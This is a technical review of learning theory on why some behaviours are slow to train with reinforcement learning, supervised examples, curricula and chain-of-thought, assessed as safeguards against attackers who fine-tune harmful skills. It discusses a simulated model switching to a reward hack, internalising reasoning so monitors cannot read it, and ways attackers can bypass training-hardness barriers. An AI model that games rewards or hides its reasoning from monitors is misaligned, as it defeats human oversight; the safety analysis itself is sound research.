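In supervised training, every example comes with the correct answer. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own outputs and receives a score, called the reward, for each one. Policy gradient methods then raise the probability of the sampled outputs in proportion to their reward. A model that almost never produces the rewarded behaviour therefore has very little to learn from, even if it could easily learn the same behaviour from examples.

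### One choice, two training signals

Suppose a model shows some behaviour with probability p, and a single weight θ determines p through the logistic function p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). This is the two-option case of the softmax function, with which language models turn a list of numbers, called logits, into probabilities. The behaviour earns a reward of 1 and everything else earns 0, so the expected reward is p. Its slope in θ is p(1 − p). With small steps, θ therefore moves at speed p(1 − p), and p moves at that speed times the slope:

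dp/dt = p²(1 − p)²,

where t is again the number of steps times the learning rate. The time for p to rise from p₀ to one half is

1/p₀ − 1/(1 − p₀) + 2·ln((1 − p₀)/p₀).

For p₀ = 0.0001 this is about 10,000 units, and the first 5,000 only take p from 0.0001 to 0.0002.

Now suppose someone trains the same model on written examples of the behaviour. The supervised loss is −log p, so θ moves at speed 1 − p, and

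dp/dt = p(1 − p)².

The rise from 0.0001 to one half now takes about 10 units. The model, the behaviour and the optimiser are the same in both cases, but training is a thousand times slower with one signal than with the other. A claim that a behaviour is hard to train is therefore incomplete unless the signal is specified.

Reinforcement learning algorithms also differ in what they maximise. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, showed that several popular ones, given rewards of 0 or 1, maximise different increasing functions of p. The classic policy gradient algorithm, REINFORCE, maximises p. Rejection sampling, which trains only on the model's correct answers, approximately maximises log p, as supervised training does. GRPO, a common choice for language models, samples a group of answers, subtracts the group's average reward from each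 reward, and divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. An idealised version with very large groups maximises 2·arcsin(√p). For the single-choice model, this gives dp/dt = (p(1 − p))^(3/2) and the times in the third column.

| Starting probability | REINFORCE | GRPO, idealised | Supervised examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 108 | 20 | 6 |
| 0.0001 | 10,000 | 200 | 10 |
| 0.000001 | 1,000,000 | 2,000 | 15 |

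### The wait for the first reward

These times assume exact gradients, which for a language model would require a sum over every possible output. Real algorithms estimate the gradient from samples. If p is 0.0001, the first success takes 10,000 attempts on average, and there is a 37% chance that 10,000 attempts include no success. Such low probabilities are common in long tasks. A model that makes 40 choices in a row and gets each one right 80% of the time completes the whole task about once in 7,500 attempts.

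In the basic version of REINFORCE, a failure leaves θ unchanged, and a success moves it exactly as far as one supervised example would. The algorithm is therefore equivalent to supervised training on examples that the model must generate itself. With a learning rate of 0.1, either method needs about 100 nonzero updates to reach p = 0.5, which takes about 100 steps of supervised training but about 100,000 attempts with REINFORCE.

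Giving rare successes more weight seems to avoid this cost, but the number of samples limits how much weight they can get. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes a method, MaxRL, that divides the summed updates by the number of successes instead of the number of samples N. The paper proves that the average update then follows a truncated series for log p with N terms. Relative to REINFORCE, this multiplies the gradient by

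(1 − (1 − p)^N)/p,

which is close to N when p is far below 1/N. With 16 samples per step and p = 0.0001, the factor is therefore about 16, not the 10,000 of the full log p objective. Reaching one half takes about 630 units instead of 10,000, but each step uses 16 samples, so the total number of attempts is about the same as for REINFORCE with one sample per step. For GRPO with groups of 16, Davis and Recht's formulas give a factor of only √15, or about 3.9, and a time of about 2,600 units instead of the idealised 200.

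With any of these methods, a prompt does not affect the weights in a step where all its samples fail. Davis and Recht conclude that if neither the base model nor the engineer can produce correct answers, no version of policy gradient can make progress.

### When rewards hardly vary

With graded rewards, a model can receive plenty of reward and still learn slowly, because policy gradient responds to differences between outputs. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved that for any single prompt, the gradient of the expected reward is at most

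6·L·J·s^(2/3).

Here s is the standard deviation of the reward across the model's own outputs, L is the output length in tokens, and J measures how strongly the weights affect the logits. The bound does not depend on the average reward. If nearly all likely outputs earn the same mediocre score, the gradient is nearly zero, even if much better outputs exist.

For a reward of 0 or 1, s is √(p(1 − p)), or about 0.01 when p is 0.0001. In the single-choice example L and J are both 1, so the theorem limits the gradient to 0.28, while the actual gradient is 0.0001. The theorem identifies a real cause of slow training, but its bound greatly understates how slow training is here. Razin and colleagues proved a sharper result for linear models with perpendicular inputs, and it matches the example. In these models, reinforcement learning needs time of at least the order of 1/s², while supervised training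 needs at most the order of ln(1/s).

They also tested whether the small gradient is harmful apart from the difficulty of finding good outputs. They pretrained small networks on classification data with several randomly added labels per example, then rewarded a single label. For some examples, this label was not among those used in pretraining, so the network gave it very little probability. Because there were so few labels, they could compute the gradient exactly instead of estimating it from samples. Reinforcement learning still failed to reach a high reward on those examples in a reasonable time, while supervised training succeeded quickly.

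A higher learning rate did not help in Razin and colleagues' experiments with language models. On NarrativeQA, a set of questions about stories, reinforcement learning alone reached an average training reward of 0.10, and learning rates 10, 100 and 1,000 times higher all gave lower rewards. They explain that a larger step also enlarges the updates from other prompts, so prompts with little reward variation still contribute almost nothing. Adam does not solve this problem, because it rescales the gradient of the whole batch.

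A short period of supervised training beforehand raised the reward to 0.54. Even with 1% of the labelled inputs and 40% of the usual supervised steps, the later reinforcement learning reached 96% of the reward it achieved after full supervised training. A developer who relies on a behaviour being too rare to reinforce would therefore have to rule out even a small set of demonstrations.

### A lower bound on time

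A small gradient at the start does not prove that training will be slow, because the gradient might grow quickly. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, closed this gap for reinforcement learning from human feedback. In that procedure, a reward model trained on human preferences scores the outputs. They proved that when the reward variance is low, the higher derivatives of the objective are small too, which prevents the gradient from growing rapidly. If V is the variance of the reward for the initial model, averaged over the training prompts, the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least of the order of

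V^(−1/3).

The exponent comes from the earlier theorem. The variance is the square of the standard deviation, so the gradient is at most on the order of V^(1/3). With small steps, the weights move at a speed equal to the size of the gradient, so covering a fixed distance takes time at least proportional to V^(−1/3).

This result sets a minimum training time for general language models under exact policy gradient with small steps, but the bound is weak. If the variance falls by a factor of 1,000, the guaranteed minimum time rises only tenfold. In the single-choice example with p = 0.0001, V^(−1/3) is about 22, whereas training takes about 10,000 units. The bound also leaves out factors that depend on the output length, the network and the size of the improvement.

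Averaging over prompts causes a further problem for safety. If a harmful behaviour has almost no reward variance on its own prompts, but the training set also contains high-variance tasks, V is not small. The theorem then does not rule out that the weights move quickly, or that training on the other tasks makes the harmful behaviour more common.

In the experiments, variance was a useful predictor of early progress. Razin and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter language model using reward models that differed in accuracy and in the variance they produced, after putting the reward models' scores on the same scale. A separate, high-quality reward model stood in for true human preferences. After one pass through the data, initial variance had a correlation of 0.98 with the gain in the reward used for training and 0.83 with the gain in true reward.

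They also constructed a reward that ranked every pair of outputs correctly but gave them only slightly different scores. This reward had the lowest variance of all, and training on it raised the true reward more slowly than training on less accurate reward models did. The largest reward models in these experiments had 8 billion parameters, but the language models trained with them had at most 3 billion.

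### Rewards that lead training away from the best output

A reward can slow training in ways other than having low variance. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when the reward used in training is wrong for some outputs. Its theory covers a single prompt and a softmax model that is linear in fixed features of each output, again with exact gradients.

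Some errors in the reward hardly affect training, because policy gradient multiplies an output's influence by its current probability. Shang and colleagues prove that if two rewards differ only on outputs that are improbable enough at the start, training with either reward gives nearly the same model up to a chosen time T. For features of length 1, a reward difference of 1 and a permitted discrepancy of 1%, those outputs must have a total starting probability below 0.02·e^(−10T). This guarantees that a rare behaviour is hard to train, but for a starting probability of one in a billion, the guarantee lasts only 1.7 units of time. In a model with just two outputs and perpendicular features, such an output would stay rare for hundreds of millions of units.

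Other errors can slow training or speed it up. Suppose a model has three possible outputs, each with its own logit.

| Output | Reward | Starting probability |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | 0 | about 90% |
| Mediocre | 0.5 | about 10% |
| Best | 1 | 0.01% |

Each output's logit changes at a rate equal to the output's probability times its advantage, which is its reward minus the current average reward. The average reward starts at about 0.05, so the mediocre output's logit rises about 470 times faster than the best one's. The mediocre output soon has most of the probability. In the approximate solution of these equations, the best output's probability falls below one in a million before it recovers, and the best output takes about 3 million units of time to become the most probable. If the mediocre output wrongly received a reward of 0, this would take only about 5,500 units.

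The 3 million units come from the formula 0.03/p², where p is the best output's starting probability. The delay is therefore proportional to 1/p², whereas the single-choice delay was proportional only to 1/p. Shang and colleagues prove more generally that attraction to mediocre outputs can stall training for an arbitrarily long time. A reward error that lowers the reward of a mediocre output can therefore help if that output starts out more likely than the best one. An error that gives a bad output a mediocre reward can cause such a stall.

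This complicates the usual advice to reward partial success. Partial credit can speed up learning if partly correct and fully correct outputs share features, as intermediate terms did for staircase targets. But it can slow training if the two kinds of output mainly compete for probability. Shang and colleagues found that partial credit can hurt training when the initial model is noticeably more likely to produce partly correct outputs than fully correct ones.

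The trap can also delay an unwanted behaviour. Geodesic, a research group working on AI alignment, simulated a model that can either solve tasks faithfully, which works 80% of the time, or use a hack that always earns the reward. If the hack starts out rare enough, a model trained with exact gradients first learns the faithful solution, but with enough further training it switches to the hack, which still earns a higher reward on average.

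If both behaviours earn the same reward, the more common one extends its lead throughout training, and that lead can be permanent. This result holds only for exact gradients. When Geodesic estimated the gradient from small groups of samples, runs from the same starting point ended with different behaviours, depending on which outputs were sampled in the first few steps. A starting point that was safe with exact gradients sometimes led to the hack. The simulations used only three actions, and Geodesic does not claim that language models behave the same way.

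### Exponential time in long tasks

Delays of this type can build on one another when a task has many stages. Li, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, constructed an environment in which they do. An agent moves between states, chooses one of at most three actions in each, and collects rewards. Future rewards count less by a factor γ per step, so the agent effectively looks ahead about 1/(1 − γ) steps. Every state has its own logits, all actions start out equally likely, training starts from every state equally often, and the gradients are exact. Policy gradient still needs at least

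(c₁/η)·|S|^(2^(c₂/(1−γ)))

steps to come within 0.07 of the best possible average value, where |S| is the number of states, η is the learning rate, and c₁ and c₂ are constants.

The environment contains a chain of key states. The first two each take at least about |S|/η steps to learn. Each later key state takes at least roughly T^1.5 steps, where T is the number of steps taken to learn the key state two places earlier. If one key state took 1,000 steps, those two, four and six places later would take at least about 32,000, 5.6 million and 13 billion. The single-choice example suggests how this can happen. Until the agent has learned the correct action in the earlier state, the correct action in the later one can look worse than an alternative, and training lowers its probability. The longer this lasts, the rarer the correct action becomes and the longer it takes to recover.

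No action is rare at the start in this environment, so a high initial success rate for each individual choice does not guarantee fast training. But the theorem is a worst-case result about an environment built to be hard, and nobody has shown that ordinary language-model tasks share its structure. The theorem requires γ above 0.96 and at least on the order of (1 − γ)^(−6) states, which is already 244 million at γ = 0.96. It gives no values for the constants.

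The difficulty also depends on the algorithm. Natural policy gradient avoids the exponential delay. It is a form of preconditioning that corrects for how strongly each weight affects the output probabilities. The number of steps it takes does not depend on the number of states and grows only like 1/(1 − γ)². In the single-choice example, this correction divides the gradient by p(1 − p), so θ moves at constant speed and p reaches one half in about 9 units instead of 10,000.

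Like Newton's method, however, natural policy gradient is impractical for language models because its matrix is too large to invert, as Razin and colleagues point out. They also proved in 2023 that PPO, a popular algorithm based on related ideas, has the same gradient as ordinary policy gradient at the start of each round of updates, so that gradient also vanishes when rewards hardly vary. Even an exact correction would not remove the wait for the first reward when the gradient is estimated from samples.

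### What the base model has to cover

An algorithm might search for good outputs instead of relying on the model to produce them by chance. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, asked how much more efficient this could make training. Their answer depends on coverage, which is how much probability the base model (the model before reinforcement learning) assigns to good responses.

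Regularised reinforcement learning maximises reward minus β times a penalty for moving away from the base model. The coverage coefficient C is the largest ratio, over all responses, of the optimal model's probability to the base model's. If the optimal model almost always gives a certain answer and the base model gives it once in 10,000 attempts, C is about 10,000.

Foster and colleagues separately count the responses that receive a reward and the responses that the algorithm samples from the model. An algorithm that deliberately explores doesn't need good coverage to learn from few rewards. The number of rewards it needs grows only polynomially with the number of features, however rare the good responses are. But for linear softmax models with enough features, and with rewards that vary by at most 1, any algorithm that does not try a substantial share of all possible responses must draw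 at least on the order of min(C, e^(1/(2β))) samples from the model.

In the proof, one good response is hidden among many. An algorithm can find it by drawing about C samples from the base model, or by guessing the weights that would make it likely, which takes a number of guesses exponential in the number of features. Foster and colleagues also give an algorithm, SpannerSampling, that needs few rewards and draws a number of samples that grows in proportion to C, apart from polynomial factors in other quantities. So C limits even the best possible algorithm in this setting, not just REINFORCE.

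The lower bound assumes that the algorithm can obtain rewards only for responses it samples from the model. It does not apply if someone can write the hidden response down or copy it from another model. The bound is also a worst-case result, so a particular rare behaviour may be easier to find if related behaviours provide information about it.

Exploring a long response one step at a time can make a rare solution much easier to find. Suppose a solution has ten steps and the base model gets each step right with probability 1/10. The complete solution has probability one in ten billion, but each correct step appears about once in ten tries. Under an additional assumption about the form of the optimal model, Foster and colleagues replace the coverage of whole responses with the coverage of individual steps. A barrier that depends on the rarity of a complete harmful plan could therefore be much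 weaker against an attacker who can recognise and reward each step.

The penalty β can keep a behaviour rare. The optimal model multiplies the base model's probability for a response by at most e^(R/β), where R is the largest difference in reward. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, the factor is about 22,000, so a behaviour that starts at one in a billion would reach at most about one in 45,000, even at the exact optimum. A developer can enforce this limit in her own training, but an attacker with the weights can set β to zero.

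### Estimating the difficulty before training

If an automatic checker can recognise the behaviour, a developer can estimate p by sampling the base model many times. To show that p is probably below one in a million, she would need about 3 million samples without a success. For rewards of 0 or 1, the reward variance is p(1 − p), so measuring it adds nothing to an estimate of p. For graded rewards, the variance shows whether the rewards of likely outputs differ enough to produce a useful gradient. Razin and colleagues estimated the variance from ten outputs per prompt, which is enough to find prompts where the reward rarely changes. But ten samples would almost never distinguish a behaviour with probability 0.0001 from one that the model cannot produce.

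The loss from pretraining is a poor substitute for this measurement. In *The Coverage Principle*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained models on a graph reasoning task and tested them with Best-of-N, which draws N answers and keeps the best. Further training steadily brought the models' output distribution closer to that of the data, but coverage sometimes got worse. Coverage predicted success at large N better than average closeness to the data did. However, developers generally can't measure coverage directly, because the paper's definition compares the model with the true distribution of the data, which is usually unknown.

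A developer who has a specific harmful text can compute its probability from the model's logits without sampling. That probability is a lower bound on the probability of the behaviour, because other texts may show it too. A hardness guarantee would need an upper bound, which this method cannot provide.

The measured success rate also depends on the prompt. If a better prompt adds 5 to the logit in the single-choice example, p rises from 0.0001 to about 1.5%, and reinforcement learning with that prompt takes about 76 units instead of 10,000. A low average success rate on ordinary prompts is therefore weak evidence that an attacker who can choose the training prompts would find the behaviour hard to train.

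The estimate can be even more misleading when a model can do a task but rarely tries. Suppose two models each succeed at a task once in 10,000 samples. The first always tries and nearly always fails, while the second tries in only one sample in 10,000 but succeeds whenever it does. Sampling gives the same success rate and reward variance for both. But a few supervised examples of trying, even ones with wrong answers, could raise the second model's success rate to nearly 100% without helping the first.

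The measured success rate can also make training look much faster than it will be, because a model might succeed in tests but avoid the behaviour during training. Exploration guarantees in a debate safety case are meant to rule this out. Drawing more samples under the same conditions would not reveal either problem, because they would come from the same distribution. The developer would have to change the conditions, for example by briefly fine-tuning the model on examples of attempts and then measuring its success rate again.

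## What changes for pretrained models and large-scale training

The sample bounds mostly apply to a network trained from random weights by plain SGD with a small learning rate. The network sees independent examples in random order, each with only a final label. Developers of large language models depart from all of these conditions, and each departure can make a target much easier to learn than the bounds suggest.

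### Starting weights that already point towards the target

For a single-index target, the bound depends on the starting overlap m₀ between the neuron's weights and the hidden direction. Random weights give an overlap of about d^(−1/2). Suppose instead that pretraining has left an overlap of 0.1 and the target has information exponent k = 4. The overlap m then grows at rate m³, as before, and takes about 1/(2m₀²) units of time to become large, which is 50 units for any d.

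Noise still limits the learning rate η. Each step's noise shrinks the overlap m by a fraction of about η²d/2, while the useful slope raises it by a fraction of ηm². Ignoring constant factors, η can therefore be at most about m₀²/d, and training takes about d/m₀⁴ samples.

| Inputs d | Time, random start | Time, overlap 0.1 | Samples, random start | Samples, overlap 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 500 | 50 | 10⁹ | 10⁷ |
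| 1,000,000 | 500,000 | 50 | 10¹⁸ | 10¹⁰ |

From the informed start, the number of samples needed grows in proportion to d instead of d³. Ren and colleagues found the same dependence on the starting overlap m₀ in networks with many neurons, where the time to learn a direction is inversely proportional to m₀^(k−2). Their theorem assumes random starting weights, so applying the formula to a starting overlap of 0.1 is an extrapolation.

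An overlap of 0.1 is very hard to detect by testing the model. With k = 4, the correlation between the neuron's output and the label is 0.1⁴, or 0.0001, so detecting it would take about 100 million examples. A developer could find that a pretrained model does no better than chance and still be wrong to apply the bound for random weights.

Whether real pretraining provides such an overlap depends on how the new task relates to the old data. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) represents the main concept from pretraining as one direction v and defines an alignment coefficient |v·v*|, where v* is the direction the model must learn for the new task. The coefficient is easy to set in a theoretical model like this one, but nobody knows its value for a language model learning a harmful skill.

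A pretrained model may be able to learn a new behaviour without further training. *Pretrained transformer efficiently learns low-dimensional target functions in-context* (2024) studies single-index targets whose hidden directions all lie in a subspace of dimension r, much smaller than the input dimension d. The number of pretraining samples grows as a power of d. The pretrained model can then learn a new target from examples in its prompt, and the number of examples it needs grows as a power of r. If both powers were 3, with d = 1,000 and r = 10, pretraining would take on the order of a billion samples and learning a new target would take about a thousand examples. The weights don't change while the model reads the prompt, so a lower bound on training steps would give no protection against behaviour learned this way.

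### When pretraining slows fine-tuning

An informed start can also cause a delay. In *When pre-training hurts LoRA fine-tuning*, Nwemadji, Loureiro and Barbier (2026) analyse a single neuron whose frozen pretrained weights are μu, where u is the target direction and μ lies between 0 and 1. Fine-tuning adds a correction s·v, where the number s and the direction v are both trainable. Both s and the overlap of v with u start at about d^(−1/2).

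The time until the correction becomes noticeable is usually proportional to log d, even for Hermite targets of high degree. The multiplier depends on μ. For a linear target, the loss is

(1 − μ)² − 2(1 − μ)sm + s²,

where m is the overlap of v with u. The middle term makes s and m increase each other at a rate proportional to 1 − μ, while the last term pulls s back to zero. Solving the equations near the start shows that the wait at μ = 0.9 is about 60 times as long as near μ = 0.

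This delay is poor protection against an attacker. At μ = 0.9 the starting loss is only 1% of its value at μ = 0, so the model already does most of what the attacker wants. The delay also comes from LoRA, because s starts near zero and v starts in a random direction. If the attacker trained the full weights of this linear model, the remaining error would shrink exponentially from the first step.

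Some targets come closer to a real barrier. Nwemadji and colleagues proved that for He₃ and every higher odd Hermite polynomial, there is at least one value of μ where the two quantities stop reinforcing each other and the wait is no longer proportional to log d. For He₃, this value is close to 0.325. But an attacker can remove this barrier by training on squared labels first and then switching back to the original ones.

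They also fine-tuned small vision transformers from successive pretraining checkpoints. On one pair of image tasks, accuracy on the original task rose from 73.1% to 75.3% and then 76.0% across three checkpoints. After 100 epochs of LoRA fine-tuning from those checkpoints, accuracy on the new task was 40.3%, 37.5% and 35.6%. Longer pretraining made this model somewhat harder to adapt, but a difference of 4.7 percentage points is far too small to serve as a safeguard.

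### Written intermediate steps

The data can remove a barrier even if the weights start out random. For example, a parity of 32 secret bits among 64 could depend on any of about 1.8 × 10¹⁸ sets of bits. Someone who knows the set can compute the parity with 31 products, by multiplying the secret bits in pairs, then multiplying the results in pairs, and so on. Each product combines two input bits or earlier products, so there are at most 4,371 pairs to choose from. If the training examples include all 31 products, the learner can find each pair separately.

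*Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks* (Wies, Levine and Shashua, 2022) proves this for recurrent networks, which read their input one item at a time. During training, the network receives the correct earlier steps as input and has to predict the next one (teacher forcing). SGD then learns a parity of half the input bits in a number of updates polynomial in d. Without the intermediate steps, full gradient descent needs exponentially many updates.

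At test time the network must use its own earlier answers, so a mistake in one step can cause mistakes in later steps. Wies and colleagues show that the error rate of the final answer is at most the sum of the error rates of all the steps. If each of 31 steps fails once in 1,000 cases, the final answer is wrong in at most 3.1% of cases.

They also trained transformers the size of BERT-base, a widely used language model from 2018, on parities of half the input bits. With 32 input bits, the model learned the task easily with intermediate steps, but without them it had learned nothing after more than two million updates.

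Kim and Suzuki (2024) proved in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* that a one-layer transformer can learn the whole task in a single update. The trainable weights control attention, which sets how strongly each position draws on each earlier one. At the start, every position draws equally on all earlier ones. The gradient for step c then contains averages of the product x_a·x_b·x_c over the n training examples. If a and b are the correct pair, x_a·x_b equals x_c, so the average is exactly 1. For most other pairs, it is about 1/√n. With somewhat more than d² examples and a large learning rate, one update moves every step's attention to its correct pair.

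This transformer has a built-in function that turns the average of two bits into their product, so it only has to learn which positions to use. Teacher forcing also gives it the correct results of earlier steps. When the model uses its own outputs during training instead, errors in early steps obscure the signal for later ones. Kim and Suzuki proved that log₂ k updates (five for k = 32) are still enough if a check blocks each level of the calculation until the previous one works.

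The experiments used 64 input bits, 32 secret bits, 100,000 examples, smaller learning rates and 350 passes through the data. A model trained only on final answers never did better than always outputting zero. A model trained with a loss on every step, but using its own outputs, learned some of the early steps and then became unstable. Adding either teacher forcing or the check solved the problem.

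Intermediate steps can help with far more than parity. Wies and colleagues proved that, with enough of them, a recurrent network can efficiently learn any function that a computer can evaluate in polynomial time. Each step corresponds to one logic gate in a circuit for the function. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient algorithm can learn some of these functions from final answers alone. The intermediate steps make them learnable by revealing the secret that the cryptography protects.

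The proof needs a number of intermediate steps that grows with the size of the circuit. Wies and colleagues leave open whether a few well-chosen steps could give a similar advantage. For a harmful skill, the attacker would also need a source of correct steps. Textbooks, published case studies and a stronger model's outputs could supply some, so a bound for training on final answers alone covers only part of what an attacker might do.

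### Removing the steps afterwards

After a model has learned a behaviour by writing out its reasoning, training can remove the written steps, so a monitor can no longer read them. *Learning through Internalization* (2026) proves that this works for a simplified one-layer transformer learning a hidden parity, although training on final answers from the start is computationally hard. The model first learns with written steps, and training then shortens the written part until the model outputs the answer at once.

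*Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (2026) trains a transformer to internalize the chain of thought for a parity of k bits in log₂ k stages. Each stage removes one level of the written calculation, and one layer of the transformer takes over that level, so a parity of 32 bits needs five stages.

The final model computes a function that direct training would almost never find. These theorems therefore show that a function can be hard to learn with one training method but easier with another. They also weaken any argument that a model's hidden computation must be simple because SGD could not have found a complicated one directly.

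*Learn Your Own Thoughts* (2026) reports a related experiment on a parity of 10 randomly chosen bits. When the tasks became gradually harder and the limit on intermediate tokens rose with the difficulty, the model's accuracy stayed nearly perfect through all 20 phases of training. With the same sequence of tasks but no intermediate tokens, the model got steadily worse.

### The order of the examples

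A curriculum, which presents easier examples before harder ones, can help without any extra labels. Suppose that in the easier examples, each of 100 input bits is +1 with probability 95%, so its mean is 0.9. A parity of ten secret bits has a covariance of 0.9⁹ × 0.19, or about 0.07, with each secret bit and zero with the others. About a thousand examples are enough to tell the secret bits from the rest. With balanced bits, there is no such correlation, and a learner faces the 17 trillion possible sets from the earlier example.

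*Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum* (2023) explains the effect in terms of staircases. If we write each bit as its mean plus a deviation, the product of ten bits expands into terms containing one deviation, two deviations and so on. These terms let SGD learn the otherwise hard product in steps.

*A Mathematical Model for Curriculum Learning for Parities* (2023) finds that fully connected networks trained only on biased inputs fit them perfectly but still make errors on balanced inputs, because the training data contains almost no inputs with roughly equal numbers of +1 and −1. Training therefore has to start with biased inputs and then move to balanced ones.

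The order of training examples can affect how hard a behaviour is to learn, even if the examples themselves stay the same. *Provable Advantage of Curriculum Learning on Parity Targets with Mixed Inputs* (2023) considers learning a parity from data in which a small fraction of the inputs, such as 1%, are strongly biased. In random order, the ordinary examples dominate every batch, and learning the parity is about as hard as it would be without the biased inputs. If the biased inputs come first, the network can learn it. Someone who tests a dataset in shuffled order could therefore conclude that the behaviour is hard to train, even though sorting the same data would make it easy.

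Similar results exist for post-training. *Provable Benefit of Curriculum in Transformer Tree-Reasoning Post-Training* (2025) proves an advantage for curricula that build on reasoning steps the base model can already produce. This setup is closer to how developers train reasoning models, but the result depends on how well the base model covers those steps.

### Large learning rates

The limit of 2/λ_max on the learning rate η, where λ_max is the largest curvature, is derived for a fixed quadratic loss. Real networks often train at that limit. In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021), Cohen and colleagues found that the largest curvature tends to rise during full-batch gradient descent until it reaches about 2/η, then stays near that value. The loss rises on some steps but keeps falling over longer periods.

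A network with two weights and loss (w₁w₂ − 1)²/2 shows how training can stay stable. Every pair of weights with product 1 is a solution, and the largest curvature there is w₁² + w₂². At (2, 0.5) this is 4.25. With η = 0.5, the stability limit is 4, so gradient descent cannot settle at this solution. Any small error r = w₁w₂ − 1 grows and changes sign from step to step, but each step also multiplies w₁² − w₂² by 1 − η²r². This makes the two weights more equal, which lowers the curvature. Once the curvature falls below 4, the error shrinks and training converges.

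This adjustment fails if the weights start near (3, 1/3), where the curvature is 9.1, because the same learning rate then makes them diverge. This is consistent with the SpecDef experiments, in which moderate increases in curvature sometimes sped up fine-tuning but extreme ones broke the model.

A convergence proof that requires the learning rate η to be below 2/λ_max does not apply to a run where η exceeds that limit. If a hardness proof treats the curvature as fixed, it can overestimate the delay, because training may move to a flatter region where the same learning rate works.

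A larger learning rate can also change whether the information exponent or the generative exponent determines how many samples SGD needs. *From Information to Generative Exponent* (2025) studies this transition. For the target He₄, the transition could save about as many samples as reusing batches does.

### Optimisers other than plain SGD

Most of the sample bounds assume inputs that vary equally in all directions. If they don't, plain SGD can learn the wrong direction, and preconditioning can correct it. Suppose one of 100 inputs has variance 100, the rest have variance 1, and the target depends on their equally weighted sum. If the target has a linear part, the first gradient step from small weights multiplies each component of the target direction by its input's variance. The resulting direction lies almost entirely along the high-variance input and has an overlap of only 0.2 with the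 correct direction. More data does not help, but dividing each component by its input's variance recovers the correct direction exactly.

*On The Concurrence of Layer-wise Preconditioning Methods and Provable Feature Learning* (2025) proves that one full-batch SGD step can fail in this way even with a large sample, and studies optimisers that precondition each layer. A lower bound for SGD on such data would therefore reflect a weakness of SGD and be weak evidence of how hard the target is to learn.

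Adam is harder to analyse than SGD because its step sizes depend on the history of the gradients. Theorists often study signSGD instead, a simpler related method that moves every weight by the same amount in the direction that lowers the loss. *Scaling Laws of SignSGD in Linear Regression* (2026) derives how signSGD's loss falls with training and compares it with SGD's. But linear regression has no hidden direction that takes a long time to find, so the comparison does not give a version of the d^(k−1) bound for Adam.

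Theory is also weak on training that reuses data. According to *Full-Batch Gradient Descent Outperforms One-Pass SGD*, most work on single-index targets assumes one pass over the data, and analyses of full-batch training often give worse bounds on the number of samples needed. These bounds are worse because the proofs have to control the gradient for all possible weights at once, so they don't show that reusing data makes learning harder.

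### Applying growth rates to one model

Most of these theorems leave out constants and describe only how training time grows with d, but a developer has one model with one value of d. If the true training time is C·d³, the theorem holds whether C is 0.001 or 1,000.

It isn't clear what d should be for a language model, which might represent each token as 4,096 numbers and have a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens. If d is the first number, d³ is about 7 × 10¹⁰. If it is the second, d³ is about 2 × 10¹⁵. The choice changes the estimate by a factor of about 30,000, even before accounting for C.

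Some theorems formally apply only to enormous networks. The main theorem by Ren and colleagues requires d to exceed, up to a constant, a product that includes (log d)^(4k). For k = 4, with the constant and all the other factors set to 1, d must exceed about 10²⁹. The mechanism probably operates at much smaller sizes, since such conditions usually come from the proof technique. The evidence for any particular model then has to come from experiments, with the theorem as an explanation of their results.

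### Scaling laws as sums of sudden transitions

The most successful predictions about large models are scaling laws, which describe how the average loss falls as a power of model size, data or computation. Researchers found them by fitting curves to experiments, and theorists have since tried to derive them from SGD.

Ren and colleagues' result that abrupt transitions add up to a smooth curve also holds for power-law weights other than the 1/p in the earlier example. If the p-th hidden direction has weight proportional to p^(−β), with β above 1/2, SGD learns it at a time proportional to p^β. The squared error then falls as t^(−(2β−1)/β) until it reaches a floor proportional to N^(−(2β−1)), up to logarithmic factors, where N is the number of neurons. For β = 0.75, the error falls as t^(−2/3), and doubling the number of neurons lowers the floor by about 30%.

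*Sharp feature-learning transitions and Bayes-optimal neural scaling laws in extensive-width networks* (2026) reports a similar pattern for the amount of data n. In its experiments, a learned feature contributes an error of about d/n, and an unlearned feature contributes its squared weight. Learning a feature therefore reduces the error once its squared weight exceeds d/n. For β = 1, a hundred times more data lets the network learn ten times as many features and lowers the error tenfold. The exponents for trained networks matched those of the best possible statistical method, but the paper does not prove this for Adam or for the network it tested.

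*Neural Quadratic Forms* (2026) derives both effects from a minimal model with very small initial weights. The features grow at different rates, so the network learns them one after another. If the features' growth rates and strengths follow power laws, the total loss does too.

These derivations assume a power law in the target or the data and derive one in the loss. Predicting an exponent for language would require measuring β without using the loss curve. UK AISI still lists a mechanistic explanation for scaling laws as an open problem.

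The average loss is also the wrong quantity to track for safety. In Ren and colleagues' model, a developer who has fitted the loss curve knows how many directions the network has learned so far, but not which of them corresponds to a particular behaviour. Even an accurate extrapolation of the curve may therefore give no warning of a dangerous skill.

### Skills that depend on the random seed

The random seed sets a model's initial weights and often the order of its data. In the single-index model, waiting times differ greatly between random starts, and researchers have measured something similar in language models.

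Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, examined Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds per size. One test was whether the model could continue a repeated sequence of numbers. Some of the smaller models had not learned to do this by the end of training. All ten models with 160 million parameters and all ten with 410 million did learn it, but at different times. Larger models learned it earlier on average, and in each successful run the probability of the correct answer jumped between two saved checkpoints.

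The jump coincided with new attention patterns. Baherwani and colleagues copied the patterns of up to 16 heads from the checkpoint after the jump into the one before it, which recovered most of the improvement. Attention was therefore the bottleneck, and the rest of the earlier model was already nearly good enough. The test used one prompt per task, although the paper reports that the findings also hold with several.

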